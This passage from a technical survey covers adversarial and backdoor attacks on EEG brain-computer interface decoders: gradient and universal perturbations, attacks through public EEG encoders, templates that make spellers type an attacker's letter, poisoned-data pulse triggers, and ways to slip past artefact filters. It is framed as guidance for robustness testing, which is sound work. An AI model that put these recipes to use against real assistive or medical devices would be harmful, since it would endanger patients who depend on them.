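$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,f(x))\right).$$

This is ordinary FGSM when the decoder's prediction is correct, but when the prediction is wrong, the step pushes the decoder away from it, possibly towards the correct one.

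Zhang and Wu tested three networks: EEGNet, the larger DeepCNN (also called DeepConvNet) and ShallowCNN. The tasks were the P300, four-class motor imagery, and the error-related response, a signal that appears when a person sees a device make a mistake. The budget was 0.05 for motor imagery and 0.1 for the other two. In the grey-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute network on the target's own training data. The table gives EEGNet's balanced accuracy in percent when it was trained and tested on the same person.

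| Condition | P300 | Error response | Motor imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Clean | 79.2 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Random noise | 79.0 | 74.4 | 65.5 |
| White-box | 22.0 | 25.2 | 15.7 |
| Grey-box, EEGNet substitute | 24.9 | 40.7 | 23.1 |
| Grey-box, DeepCNN substitute | 30.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 |
| Grey-box, ShallowCNN substitute | 65.4 | 67.0 | 35.9 |

Noise of the same size lowered the score by at most 1.5 points, so the damage came from the design of the perturbation. In every white-box test, the attack also pushed the score below chance, which was 50% or 25%. The perturbations therefore steered the decoder to wrong answers, since merely erasing the useful signal would have left it guessing at chance level.

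EEGNet's two-class scores under attack understate its weakness. An unsupervised attack that flipped every answer would also correct the wrong ones, so the P300 score would be 100 − 79.2 = 20.8%. The measured score was 22.0%. When Zhang and Wu tested the P300 decoder on people it hadn't trained on, clean accuracy was only 63.1%. The score of 37.9% under attack is little evidence of resistance, because flipping every answer would have given 36.9%.

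Transfer depended heavily on the substitute model. On the P300, an attacker who guessed the right architecture did almost as well as one with access to the target model, while one who trained ShallowCNN achieved little. The timing and frequency of the perturbations help explain this. EEGNet's were concentrated at 3 to 5 Hz in the first 0.8 seconds, DeepCNN's were slightly more scattered, and ShallowCNN's were spread almost evenly over all times and frequencies. In motor imagery, though, ShallowCNN was a better substitute for EEGNet than DeepCNN was, so a tester should try several substitutes.

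In the black-box test, the attacker played the role of someone who had bought a commercial headset. For the P300, Zhang and Wu trained the target on EEG from seven people and gave the attacker only the eighth person's EEG. The attacker ran these trials through the target and trained a substitute model on the outputs. The attacker then made a copy of each trial, shifted a fixed distance in the direction that raised the substitute's loss, ran the copies through the target, and retrained the substitute on the enlarged set. Two rounds quadrupled the data. The target EEGNet's balanced accuracy fell from 71.8% to 41.9% when the substitute was also an EEGNet, and to about 55% when it was either of the other two architectures.

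P300 spellers often average the responses to several flashes to suppress noise, so Zhang and Wu also tested averages of ten trials. Averaging raised EEGNet's clean score to 96.8%. Perturbing each of the ten trials before averaging still cut it to 30.0%, and perturbing the average directly cut it to 3.2%. The perturbations presumably survive averaging because they are designed to push in the same direction, whereas random noise tends to cancel out.

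The same perturbations also lowered the balanced accuracy of an older kind of decoder that doesn't use a neural network, from 89% on averaged trials to between 55% and 70%, depending on which network the perturbations came from. Random noise alone lowered it to 78%, so part of the drop reflects the decoder's general sensitivity to noise.

For the same-person tests, Zhang and Wu shuffled each person's trials at random before splitting them into training and test sets, so the clean scores are probably too high. The tests on new people avoid this problem and support the same conclusion.

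Jia and colleagues later repeated the comparison of access levels with leave-one-subject-out testing and stronger attacks. Their black-box attacks queried the decoder directly to find a perturbation, without using a substitute model. On six-class motor imagery, an undefended EEGNet scored 35.5% without an attack, and an average of 10.3% under white-box attacks and 26.2% under black-box ones, although the largest black-box budget was twice the largest white-box one. On the task with five non-targets per target, the corresponding scores were 77.2%, 67.0% and 69.6%. The same range of budgets lowered the score much more on motor imagery than on the other task, so a tester can't assume that a result from one task holds for another.

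### Attacking a private decoder through a public encoder

Until recently, an attacker without a copy of the decoder needed either its outputs or a substitute trained on similar data. The spread of EEG foundation models, large networks that learn general features from many recordings, has made such attacks easier because developers often publish these models. A company can download such an *encoder*, which turns a trial into a list of numbers called features, and adapt it to its own product. It can leave the encoder unchanged and train only a final layer (*linear probing*), or retrain the whole network (*full fine-tuning*). The finished decoder stays private in both cases, but the attacker can download the same encoder.

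Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, showed in August 2026 that the encoder can be enough. Their attacker has the public encoder and 20 labelled trials per class, and never queries the private decoder. The encoder can't tell left hand from right hand by itself, so the attacker builds a stand-in for the missing final layer. The attacker runs the labelled trials through the encoder and averages the features of each class to get a *prototype*, a typical "left hand" or "right hand". A new trial $x$ with features $z(x)$ then gets a score for each class $c$, equal to the cosine of the angle between its features and the prototype $p_c$. The loss is

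$$L(x,y)=-\log\frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_{c} e^{s_c(x)}},\qquad s_c(x)=\cos\big(z(x),p_c\big).$$

The loss is large when the trial resembles the other classes' prototypes more than the prototype of its own class $y$. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss through the encoder and takes one step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

The "SW" stands for *shrinkage-whitened*. Trials of the same class can vary much more along some directions of the feature space than others, and the noisy directions would dominate the comparison. Whitening corrects for this by dividing each direction by its typical spread. Because 20 trials per class are too few to estimate the spread well, the method first moves each variance 40% of the way towards the average. For LaBraM, one of the encoders, plain prototypes lowered balanced accuracy on motor imagery by 18.6 points when the victim had trained only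 a final layer. Ordinary whitening reduced the drop to 9.8 points, while shrinkage whitening increased it to 24.4. For another encoder, CBraMod, the two kinds of whitening did about equally well.

Cong and colleagues tested three general-purpose encoders on motor imagery, emotion recognition and seizure detection, with both kinds of adaptation and on both new and familiar people, for a total of 36 combinations. With a budget of 0.1 standard deviations, their attack lowered balanced accuracy by 22.9 points on average, from 60.4% to 37.5%. An earlier method, which disturbs the features without regard to the classes, lowered it by 5.9 points. With the budget halved to 0.05, the newer attack still lowered it by 15.6 points.

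Accuracy fell by an average of 31.8 points when the victim had trained only a final layer and by 14.0 points after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes the model's features, so a perturbation designed for the public version is less effective. The motor-imagery results on new people show how much the drop varies. Each cell gives balanced accuracy before and after the attack, in percent.

| Public encoder | Only the final layer trained | Full fine-tuning |
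|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 48.0 → 23.6 | 52.3 → 37.0 |
| Neuro-GPT | 41.2 → 15.6 | 54.9 → 38.6 |
| CBraMod | 45.4 → 13.5 | 53.7 → 46.8 |
| MIRepNet | 49.7 → 5.6 | 58.3 → 9.7 |

MIRepNet, which the 22.9-point average excludes, was pretrained only on motor-imagery data. Fine-tuning did not protect it, perhaps because its features already suited the task and so changed little. Companies that rely on fine-tuning for safety should therefore test whether it protects their own encoders.

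The attacker's labelled trials don't have to come from the same laboratory. The attack still lowered the decoders' performance by 16.7 points on average when it used trials from a single person in a different motor-imagery data set.

The attack works only in the digital domain. It changes every sample of every channel and needs the complete trial before it starts. The loss also uses the trial's true class, so someone attacking a live headset would have to guess the user's intention or use a predicted class, as Zhang and Wu did. Even so, the threat statement for a product built on a public encoder can no longer rule out a gradient attack on the grounds that the attacker doesn't have the product's model.

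### Reading a success rate

Suppose a decoder classifies 140 of 200 trials correctly before an attack and 60 after it, and no wrong answer becomes right. The attack has broken 80 trials. A paper could report this in three ways:

| Reported as | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 70% − 30% | 40 points |
| Success among trials first classified correctly | 80 of 140 | 57% |
| Error rate under attack | 140 of 200 | 70% |

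All three figures are correct, but the 70% includes 60 errors that the decoder made without the attack. An attack that did nothing would still leave an error rate of 30%. The 57% comes closest to measuring the effect of the attack itself, and Cong and colleagues use that definition.

If the attack also makes some wrong answers right, the same drop in accuracy can correspond to different success rates. Say the attack makes 90 right answers wrong and accidentally makes 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy still falls by 40 points, but the success rate is now 90 of 140, or 64%.

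Papers should report a success rate for random noise as well as for the attack, because accuracy alone can hide how many correct answers the noise overturns. In one of Cong and colleagues' motor-imagery tests with LaBraM, random noise lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 48.0% to 47.6%, but overturned 15% of the answers that had been correct. Accuracy barely changed because the noise also corrected almost as many answers as it overturned. The attack's success rate in that test was 58%, and a reader who doesn't know about the 15% would attribute the full 58% to the attack.

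Targeted attacks need a further adjustment. If the attacker wants "feet", trials that the decoder already classified as "feet" shouldn't count as successes.

The number of accuracy points a decoder loses also depends on its accuracy before the attack. In Zhang and Wu's white-box tests on motor imagery, EEGNet lost 51 points when it had trained on the same person and 21 points on new people. Its accuracy on new people started at 45.0%, only 20 points above chance, so the smaller loss doesn't show that it was more robust. Testers learn nothing from attacking a decoder that starts at chance, and one of the networks in Chowdhury and Hossain's comparison scored 24.9% on four classes before any attack.

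Some papers report Cohen's kappa, a score that accounts for the chance level. It is 1 for a perfect decoder, 0 for guessing and negative for anything worse. With equally common classes it is $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the chance level. *Assessing robustness to adversarial attacks in attention-based networks* (Sayah Ben Aissa, Korichi and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks cut the accuracy of a four-class motor-imagery decoder from 87.15% to 9.07%, and its kappa from 0.83 to −0.21, which is worse than guessing. Small test sets make it harder to tell whether a decoder is worse than guessing, since someone guessing among four classes on 100 trials will get 25 right, give or take about four.

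When events are rare, a detector can miss most of them and still have high plain accuracy. In the seizure data that Cong and colleagues used, 91% of the segments contain no seizure. Before the attack, one detector scored 94.8% in plain accuracy but only 70.1% in balanced accuracy. For an alarm, the share of seizures missed and the number of false alarms per day are easier to interpret than either accuracy figure.

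Attack results also need checking for figures that can't be right. Chowdhury and Hossain report that FGSM lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 42.35% to 5.27%, which fits the other studies. But in the same table, EEGNet's accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.1 is 50.76%, higher than with no attack. DeepConvNet's accuracy roughly doubles, from 47.66% clean to 99.44%, which means the attack wasn't working as an attack.

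A figure in the paper includes the term "robust model", so these columns may describe networks retrained on adversarial trials. That could explain the numbers, because FGSM computes its perturbation from the true class, and a network trained on such trials can learn to infer the class from the perturbation instead of the EEG. Unsupervised FGSM uses the decoder's predicted class instead, which removes most of this information about the true class.

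## Attacking a signal as it arrives: timing and reusable perturbations

The gradient attacks in the baseline test compute a perturbation from a complete trial. On a live headset, this is too late, because the decoder has received the whole trial by the time the attacker has. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Wu compares this to attacking a spoken command. The attacker has to hear the whole command to design the perturbation, and by then the smart speaker has received it too.

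The perturbation at any moment can depend only on samples that have already arrived, a constraint engineers call *causality*. One second into the trial, 128 of the 256 samples on each channel can no longer be changed, and the attacker doesn't yet know the other 128. An attacker who controls the phone's software could hold the trial back, perturb it and pass it on late, but could also just send a false command. Any other attacker has to update the perturbation continually from past samples or prepare one in advance that works whatever the user does. The main EEG studies use perturbations prepared in advance.

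An attacker who prepares the perturbation in advance must still start it at the right moment relative to the trial, which is the problem of *synchronisation*. Wu and colleagues list both problems among the obstacles to using the early attacks on a real BMI.

### One perturbation for every trial

A universal perturbation is a fixed signal $v$ that causes errors on many trials. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, computed the first ones for EEG networks by adapting an existing method from image recognition. The method goes through the training trials one at a time. Whenever $v$ fails to change the decoder's output, the method adds the smallest change to $v$ that succeeds, then reduces $v$ if it exceeds the size limit.

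Their own method, *total loss minimisation* (TLM), works on all the trials together. It solves

$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x+v,y)\big]+\alpha\,C(v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |v(c,t)|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training trials $x$ with true classes $y$, $C$ measures the size of $v$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily size counts. For an untargeted attack, $\ell$ is $\log p_y(x+v)$, the logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives the true class, so minimising it drives that probability down. For a targeted attack, $\ell$ is $-\log p_k(x+v)$, where $k$ is the attacker's chosen class.

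The procedure resembles ordinary network training, except that the decoder's weights stay fixed and only $v$ changes:

1. Start with $v=0$.
2. Add $v$ to a small batch of training trials, compute the gradient of the objective with respect to $v$, and adjust $v$ to lower the objective.
3. Clip every value of $v$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and go on to the next batch.
4. After each pass through the training trials, measure the success rate on separate validation trials and keep the best $v$ so far. Stop when the rate reaches a chosen level or the allotted passes run out.

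The validation step matters because the objective differs from the success rate. Lowering the true class's probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the objective as much as lowering it from 50% to 5%, although the decoder was already misclassifying the trial at 1%. The success rate here is the share of all trials on which the decoder's prediction changes, so it also counts wrong predictions that become correct.

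Liu and colleagues used a budget of 0.2 in the decoder's units, two to four times the budget in Zhang and Wu's trial-by-trial attacks. On the P300 data, 0.2 corresponds to 2 µV if the recording was in microvolts. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for decoders trained and tested on the same person, first on clean signals, then with random noise, then with the TLM perturbation.

| Network | P300 (chance 50) | Error response (chance 50) | Motor imagery (chance 25) |
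|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 79 / 79 / 50 | 63 / 64 / 50 | 50 / 48 / 25 |
| DeepCNN | 80 / 81 / 50 | 71 / 71 / 59 | 54 / 54 / 29 |
| ShallowCNN | 77 / 77 / 56 | 65 / 66 / 52 | 76 / 68 / 28 |

These scores stop at about chance because a fixed signal tends to push every trial towards the same class, whereas Zhang and Wu's perturbations pushed EEGNet well below chance. EEGNet's plain accuracy on the P300 fell to 17%, about the share of trials that are targets (one image in six), so the decoder was labelling nearly every trial "target". A wheelchair user would soon notice a decoder stuck on one answer, but it would suit an attacker who wants a seizure alarm to keep reporting "no seizure".

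The perturbations also worked on people whose EEG the attacker had never seen. For motor imagery, Liu and colleagues had up to 4,608 training trials (576 from each of eight people) and tested on the ninth person. The accuracy of all three networks fell to chance on all three tasks. Random noise explains a little of this drop, since noise alone lowered EEGNet's accuracy on motor imagery from 44% to 38%. A small part of the training set was enough to compute an effective perturbation.

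In targeted attacks on new people, EEGNet assigned 98% to 100% of perturbed trials to the chosen motor-imagery class. Across all networks and tasks, the rate ranged from 83% to 100%. These rates include trials that the decoder already placed in the chosen class without the perturbation. Noise alone can change the number of such trials, and it raised the share that EEGNet classified as "tongue" from 25% to 54%.

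Perturbations transferred unevenly between networks. On the P300, a perturbation computed on DeepCNN left a same-person EEGNet with a score of 51%, almost as low as under a direct attack. On motor imagery, one computed on EEGNet left ShallowCNN at 72%, higher than its score under random noise.

A later method trains a second network to produce the perturbations. *Generative Perturbation Network for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) reports that one generator can produce perturbations for several target classes and victim networks, and that these transfer better than earlier ones. The attacker still fixes the signal before the trial begins, so synchronisation remains a problem.

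### Starting at the wrong moment

Liu and colleagues write that an attacker can add a universal perturbation anywhere in a trial without knowing when the trial started. Their evidence comes from a *mini* version that covers only some of the channels and samples. They placed it at random positions in each trial during training and tried 30 random positions per trial in testing. It generally worked, but less well as it got shorter or covered fewer channels. They didn't measure how well the full-length perturbation works when it starts late. A later paper from the same group, *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, states that the method still needs the start time to perform best.

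This may be because most of the perturbation's energy, for EEGNet on the P300, lay between 3 and 8 Hz. A 5 Hz wave repeats every 200 milliseconds, so if it starts 100 milliseconds late, its peaks fall where its troughs should be, and it may push the decoder away from the attacker's class. Motor-imagery decoders rely more on the strength of a rhythm than on the exact timing of its peaks, so they may be easier to attack with a perturbation that starts late, but that needs measuring for each decoder.

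The task also determines how hard it is to start the attack on time. The motor-imagery decoder described earlier ignores the first half-second after the cue, so an attacker who can see the cue has some time to react. In a P300 speller, the flashes may come every 175 milliseconds in random order, too fast for anyone to follow by hand.

### Making a speller type the attacker's letter

In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed what an attacker who knows the timing can do. They tried to make two spellers, both using older signal-processing methods instead of neural networks, type letters of the attacker's choosing. They added the perturbations to public recordings in software.

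The P300 speller had a grid of 36 characters and 64 electrodes, and it ran 5, 10 or 15 rounds of flashes per letter. After each flash, its decoder labelled a stretch of EEG "target" or "non-target". To build the template, the researchers took every non-target stretch $X$ in the training data and found the direction that would move it towards "target". They scaled these directions to equal length and added them up:

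$$\tilde P=-\sum_{X}\frac{\nabla_X J(X,\text{target})}{\lVert\nabla_X J(X,\text{target})\rVert},$$

where $J(X,\text{target})$ is the loss when the label is "target". (The published formula lacks the minus sign, evidently a slip, since without it the template would push towards "non-target".) They then filtered the sum to 0.1–15 Hz, kept the first 350 milliseconds and scaled it down.

The attacker adds this template whenever the row or column of the desired letter flashes. The template lasts for two flashes but is out of step with the second, where it acts like random noise. Two people, A and B, supplied the recordings, with 100 test characters each. The attacker's results are averages over all 36 possible letters.

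| Person | Rounds of flashes | Correct letter, no attack | Correct letter under attack | Attacker's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 64% | 7% | 83% |
| A | 15 | 91% | 4% | 95% |
| B | 5 | 79% | 11% | 71% |
| B | 15 | 93% | 5% | 91% |

With 15 rounds, the attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. Extra rounds gave the attacker more chances to add the template. For person A, the attacker typed more reliably than the user did without an attack. The few letters that were still "correct" are partly due to chance, because the attacker's letter matches the user's once in 36 times.

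The templates were small. Zhang and colleagues measured their size by the *signal-to-perturbation ratio*, the power of the EEG divided by the power of the perturbation, in decibels. The P300 templates had ratios of 21 to 26 decibels during the stretches they covered, so their amplitude was about 5% to 9% of the EEG's. Random noise of the same energy hardly affected the speller.

A 90% success rate measured on only two people is weak evidence. The preprint of *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) adds eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, recorded with eight electrodes. The speller produced the attacker's letter between 3% and 100% of the time, depending on the patient, and 55% of the time on average. It became almost useless for four patients and was barely affected for one. For a wearable with few electrodes, this range is probably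 a better guide to the attack's success than the results for A and B.

The flicker (SSVEP) speller showed 40 characters flickering at 8 to 15.8 Hz. For each frequency, its decoder generated sine and cosine waves at that frequency and its multiples, then found the weighted mix of nine electrodes that best matched them. It picked the frequency with the closest match. The researchers built one perturbation template per user per letter. Using the 40 trials of the user's first block, they adjusted the template by gradient descent to improve the match with the attacker's frequency, and stopped at about 25 decibels. They tested it on the other five blocks.

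They chose the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best. The attacker's letter came out 70% to 100% of the time for six of them, and 58% and 17% of the time for the other two, subjects 3 and 25. A plain sine wave of similar energy, at a randomly chosen letter's frequency, also cut the share of correct letters from 80–90% to 48–84%. According to Wu and colleagues, Bian and colleagues later exploited this weakness by adding a square wave at the desired letter's frequency, and got that letter almost every time, whatever the wave's starting point.

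### What the attacker had to know

For the P300 speller, the attacker must know which row or column is flashing and when. Zhang and colleagues found that as the template's delay grew, the attacker's success fell quickly and the speller went back to producing the user's intended letters. They suggest hiding the timing information as a defence. The flicker template tolerated delay fairly well because the decoder uses a sine and a cosine, which together can match a wave of the right frequency wherever it starts.

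The attacker also had the decoder's details and labelled EEG from the victim, 85 characters' worth for the P300 speller or 40 trials for the flicker speller. The preprint, *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, tests the attack without either. P300 templates made from one ALS patient's data almost never worked on another's decoder. Flicker templates usually worked on other people's decoders, presumably because the flicker frequencies are the same for everybody.

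Changing the decoder also had different effects on the two tasks. The ALS templates' average success fell from 55% to 38% on a different P300 decoder. The flicker templates' average success rose from about 80% on the decoder they were built for to 97% on a second one, and their success on Subject 25 rose from 17% to 90%. Zhang and colleagues had attributed that person's resistance to individual differences, but it can't have come from the person alone if changing the decoder removed it.

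### A backdoor that needs no exact timing

In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng and colleagues found another way to avoid the need for synchronisation. The attacker poisons the training data to plant a backdoor that responds to a trigger. This requires contributing labelled trials before the decoder is trained, perhaps as an insider or by publishing a contaminated data set, but the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training data or the decoder's parameters.

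The trigger is a *narrow period pulse*, a train of short rectangular pulses described by its height $a$, period $T$, duty cycle $d$ (the fraction of each period for which the pulse is on) and phase $\phi$ (the delay before the first pulse). In each period, the added signal is

$$N(t)=\begin{cases}a, & nT+\phi\le t<nT+\phi+dT\\ 0, & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

for $n=0,1,2,\dots$. The main tests used $T=0.2$ seconds and $d=10\%$, which makes five pulses a second, each 20 milliseconds long. Because the pattern repeats, an attacker who starts it at a random moment is never more than 0.2 seconds out of step, however long the trial is. For the tests with unknown start times, the researchers gave each contaminated trial a random phase, so that the decoder learned to react to the pulses wherever they fell.

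In the 2020 preprint of *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, the contaminated trials all came from one person and numbered about 10% of the clean training set. The test data came from people whose EEG appeared in neither set. The table gives the attack success rates against EEGNet with aligned pulses. The brackets show pulse height as a share of the EEG's standard deviation.

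| Task | Weakest pulse | Middle | Strongest | Strongest, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error response | 17% (0.1) | 77% (0.2) | 91% (0.3) | 9% |
| Motor imagery, two classes | 14% (0.5) | 56% (1.0) | 87% (1.5) | 5% |
| P300 | 6% (0.001) | 98% (0.005) | 98% (0.01) | 1% |

In the last column, the pulses do little to a decoder trained on clean data. The column also clarifies the success rate, which the paper defines over "true non-target trials". EEGNet was right only about two-thirds of the time on these tasks, so a rate covering every trial outside the chosen class would start well above 1%. The researchers must have left out trials that the decoder already placed in that class.

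With random phases, success rates on all three tasks stayed far above those for clean training. The exact pulse height during use didn't matter much either. Periods of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds were largely interchangeable between training and use, but a period of one second often worked less well on the error-response and motor-imagery tasks.

The contaminated EEGNet usually kept its normal accuracy on trials without the pulse, so a routine accuracy check wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The weakest P300 pulse was an exception, lowering accuracy from 67% to 56%. The network probably couldn't detect so faint a pulse, in which case the contaminated trials acted only as mislabelled examples. The attack succeeded at most 38% of the time against an older motor-imagery decoder, but this is little evidence of resistance because the decoder's clean accuracy was about 50% on two classes, no better than chance.

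The 2023 version of the study used four-class motor imagery, pulses of 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations and half as much contamination. Contamination of 4% was generally enough for an average success rate of 60% on the error-response and motor-imagery tasks, and 1% gave 80% on the P300 task. Meng and colleagues also assigned a different waveform to each class, so the attacker could choose the decoder's output at the time of use.

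If the pulse is identical on every channel, a decoder that subtracts the average of all channels removes it completely. Adding it to a random 10% to 30% of the channels avoided this and worked about as well or better, though an attacker outside the headset may not be able to choose the channels. The researchers suggest delivering the pulse through electromagnetic interference near the electrodes, but they added all their pulses in software.

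Later work from the same line of research uses variations of this attack. *Active Poisoning* (2024) uses the same pulse with random phases and chooses which trials to contaminate, so that the attacker needs to contaminate fewer of them. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) replaces the pulse with a filter and reports success rates above 90% in most cases.

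### Timing checks for a test

The tester should start the perturbation at random moments and plot success against the delay, because an average over all delays can hide a sharp fall after the first 50 milliseconds. The tester should take the range of delays from the threat statement. An attacker who can read the speller's flash sequence may be off by a few milliseconds, while one who knows nothing about the trial could start anywhere in it. The test report should also state whether the perturbation plays once or repeats, because one that starts late and plays only once does not alter the start of the trial.

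A perturbation designed for perfect timing gives too favourable a picture of the decoder, because a competent attacker would prepare for delays. The tester can do the same by averaging over random delays $\tau$ during the design:

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\ell(x+v_\tau,y)\big],$$

where $v_\tau$ is the perturbation started $\tau$ late, under the same budget as before. Liu and colleagues' random placement and Meng and colleagues' random phases are versions of this. For a backdoor, the tester should randomise the phase both in the contaminated trials and at use.

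An attacker has to build a reusable perturbation from old recordings, so the test should use EEG from a new session on a later day, after the user has taken the headset off and put it back on. Zhang and colleagues' flicker test used later blocks of the same recording, so it shows that a template works across blocks but not that it still works after the electrodes change position. If the product recalibrates its decoder at each session, the tester should let it do so before adding the old perturbation.

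A test on a new subject can use either the decoder the attacker studied or one trained on the new subject's own EEG, and the P300 results depend on which is used. Liu and colleagues' perturbations worked on new people when the decoder stayed the same, while Zhang and colleagues' templates failed on new people who each had their own decoder. A headset that works without calibration should be tested the first way, and one that calibrates to its user should be tested the second way. In both cases, the new user's data should be kept out of the perturbation's design.

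## Keeping a perturbation imperceptible in EEG

An attack that works on time can still fail if somebody notices it. Zhang and Wu required their perturbations to be hardly detectable, and implemented this by capping the largest single value at $\epsilon$. Cong and colleagues still used only this kind of cap in August 2026. The cap is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the perturbation. Bagley and colleagues define adversarial perturbations as imperceptible to human inspection, but many wearables never show anyone the EEG trace.

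### Who or what might notice

| Observer | Where it matters | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician reading the trace | Seizure monitors, assessments of consciousness | Ask readers to pick the altered recording out of a pair |
| Artefact filter, which flags or repairs stretches spoiled by movement or bad contact | Research systems, and headsets that check signal quality | Run altered recordings through the filter, then through the decoder |
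| Statistical detector built to find tampering | Any device whose maker installs one | Count detections at a fixed rate of false alarms |
| User | Spellers, wheelchairs, feedback apps | Ask people using the live system whether anything seems wrong |

The user rarely sees the EEG and judges the device by what it does. Typing the wrong letter in a speller reveals the attack however small the perturbation is, so the number and pattern of errors affect concealment more than the perturbation's size does.

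Artefact filters look for much cruder faults than an adversarial perturbation. *EEG Data Quality in Large-Scale Field Studies in India and Tanzania* lists the thresholds of two common programs, PREP and FASTER. PREP flags a channel if its amplitude is more than five robust standard deviations from the norm, if its correlation with other channels drops below 0.4 in over 1% of two-second windows, or if it has unusually strong activity above 50 Hz. FASTER flags a stretch of recording if its range or variance is more than three standard deviations from the norm. *Robin's Viewer*, a program for labelling EEG, reconstructs each channel 50 times, each time from a quarter of the channels, and flags the channel if the real signal's correlation with the median reconstruction is below 0.75 in more than 40% of four-second segments.

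This leaves an attacker considerable room. Suppose the reconstruction normally has a correlation of 0.9 with the real channel, and the attacker adds an unrelated signal whose standard deviation is $r$ times the EEG's. The correlation becomes $0.9/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which falls to 0.75 only when $r$ is about 0.66. The P300 speller templates in *Tiny noise, big mistakes* had amplitudes 5% to 9% of the EEG's, which would leave the correlation at about 0.90.

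A filter can also spoil an attack without detecting it. *The PREP pipeline* (Bigdely-Shamlo, Mullen and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that fits sine waves to the hum from mains electricity and subtracts them, then replaces each bad channel with an estimate from the others. Any perturbation on a replaced channel disappears. PREP leaves blinks and muscle activity in place because they may carry information about the person, so a false signal shaped like a blink could pass.

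Statistical detectors are harder to evade than the human eye and may catch perturbations that people miss. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) describes perturbations from three standard attacks as tiny and difficult for human eyes to notice, and studies how to detect them automatically.

If Zhang and Wu's P300 data were in microvolts, their perturbation ranged from −1 to +1 µV, or 2 µV from peak to peak. *EEG glasses for real-time brain electrical activity monitoring* cites a clinical guideline that allows an amplifier up to 1.5 µV of peak-to-peak noise, so the perturbation would be only 0.5 µV larger than the noise allowed from the equipment.

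### Measures of size and shape

The perturbation budget caps the peak norm, the largest single value. The other usual measure of size is the energy norm:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{c,t}\delta_c(t)^2}.$$

The peak norm does not depend on how many samples reach the peak or in what order, and the energy norm does not measure how concentrated the change is. For example, in the motor-imagery trial of 5,632 numbers, changing every number by 1 µV gives about the same energy norm as changing 12 numbers by 22 µV, but the 22 µV change would look like a spike.

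The signal-to-perturbation ratio adjusts for the strength of the recording but, like the energy norm, doesn't show how concentrated the perturbation is. A burst as strong as the EEG itself, on one of 22 channels for 5% of the trial, has a ratio of 26 decibels over the whole trial. The faintest P300 speller templates had about the same ratio over the stretches of EEG they covered.

Smoothness needs a measure of its own. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes how attacks on image classifiers use *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In EEG, the order of the channels in the grid is arbitrary, so it makes sense to add up only the changes over time:

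$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{c}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big|\delta_c(t+1)-\delta_c(t)\big|.$$

*ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a study of attacks on heart recordings, instead used the variance of the steps $\delta(t+1)-\delta(t)$. The table gives these measures for three perturbations of one channel, each eight samples long with a peak of 1 µV.

| Perturbation | Samples (µV) | Energy norm | Total variation | Variance of steps |
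|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2.83 | 14 | 3.92 |
| Single jump | 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2.83 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Smooth wave | 0, 0.7, 1, 0.7, 0, −0.7, −1, −0.7 | 1.99 | 3.3 | 0.25 |

The jagged perturbation and the smooth wave have equal peaks, but the jagged one has over four times the total variation. The energy norm can't distinguish the jagged perturbation from the single jump. Total variation easily distinguishes those two, but it ranks the jump as smoother than the wave, though a reader would probably notice the jump's vertical edge first. The variance of the steps ranks the wave as smoothest, but it misses a steady upward drift, whose equal steps have zero variance.

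Smoothness can help an attacker even when nobody looks at the EEG trace. At 128 samples per second, a jagged perturbation that alternates in sign at every sample is a 64 Hz signal. If the perturbation entered at the electrodes, a decoder that keeps only 4 to 40 Hz would filter it out but let a smooth 16 Hz wave through.

Gradient attacks tend to produce jagged perturbations. FGSM sets every sample of the perturbation to either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so the perturbation jumps by $2\epsilon$ whenever the sign changes. Such jumps are easier to see in an EEG trace than in an image. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) compares changing one point in a time series to changing a whole line of an image.

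A power spectrum, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency, would immediately reveal the 64 Hz perturbation. But it discards the timing of the waves, and it averages over the trial, so it can miss a short burst. The brain's own slow rhythms can also mask a slow perturbation.

Measuring the correlation between neighbouring electrodes is another way to check for a perturbation. These electrodes record much of the same activity, so a perturbation computed separately for each tends to lower their correlation. Adding an identical signal to both raises it, so a check for low correlation alone would miss that perturbation.

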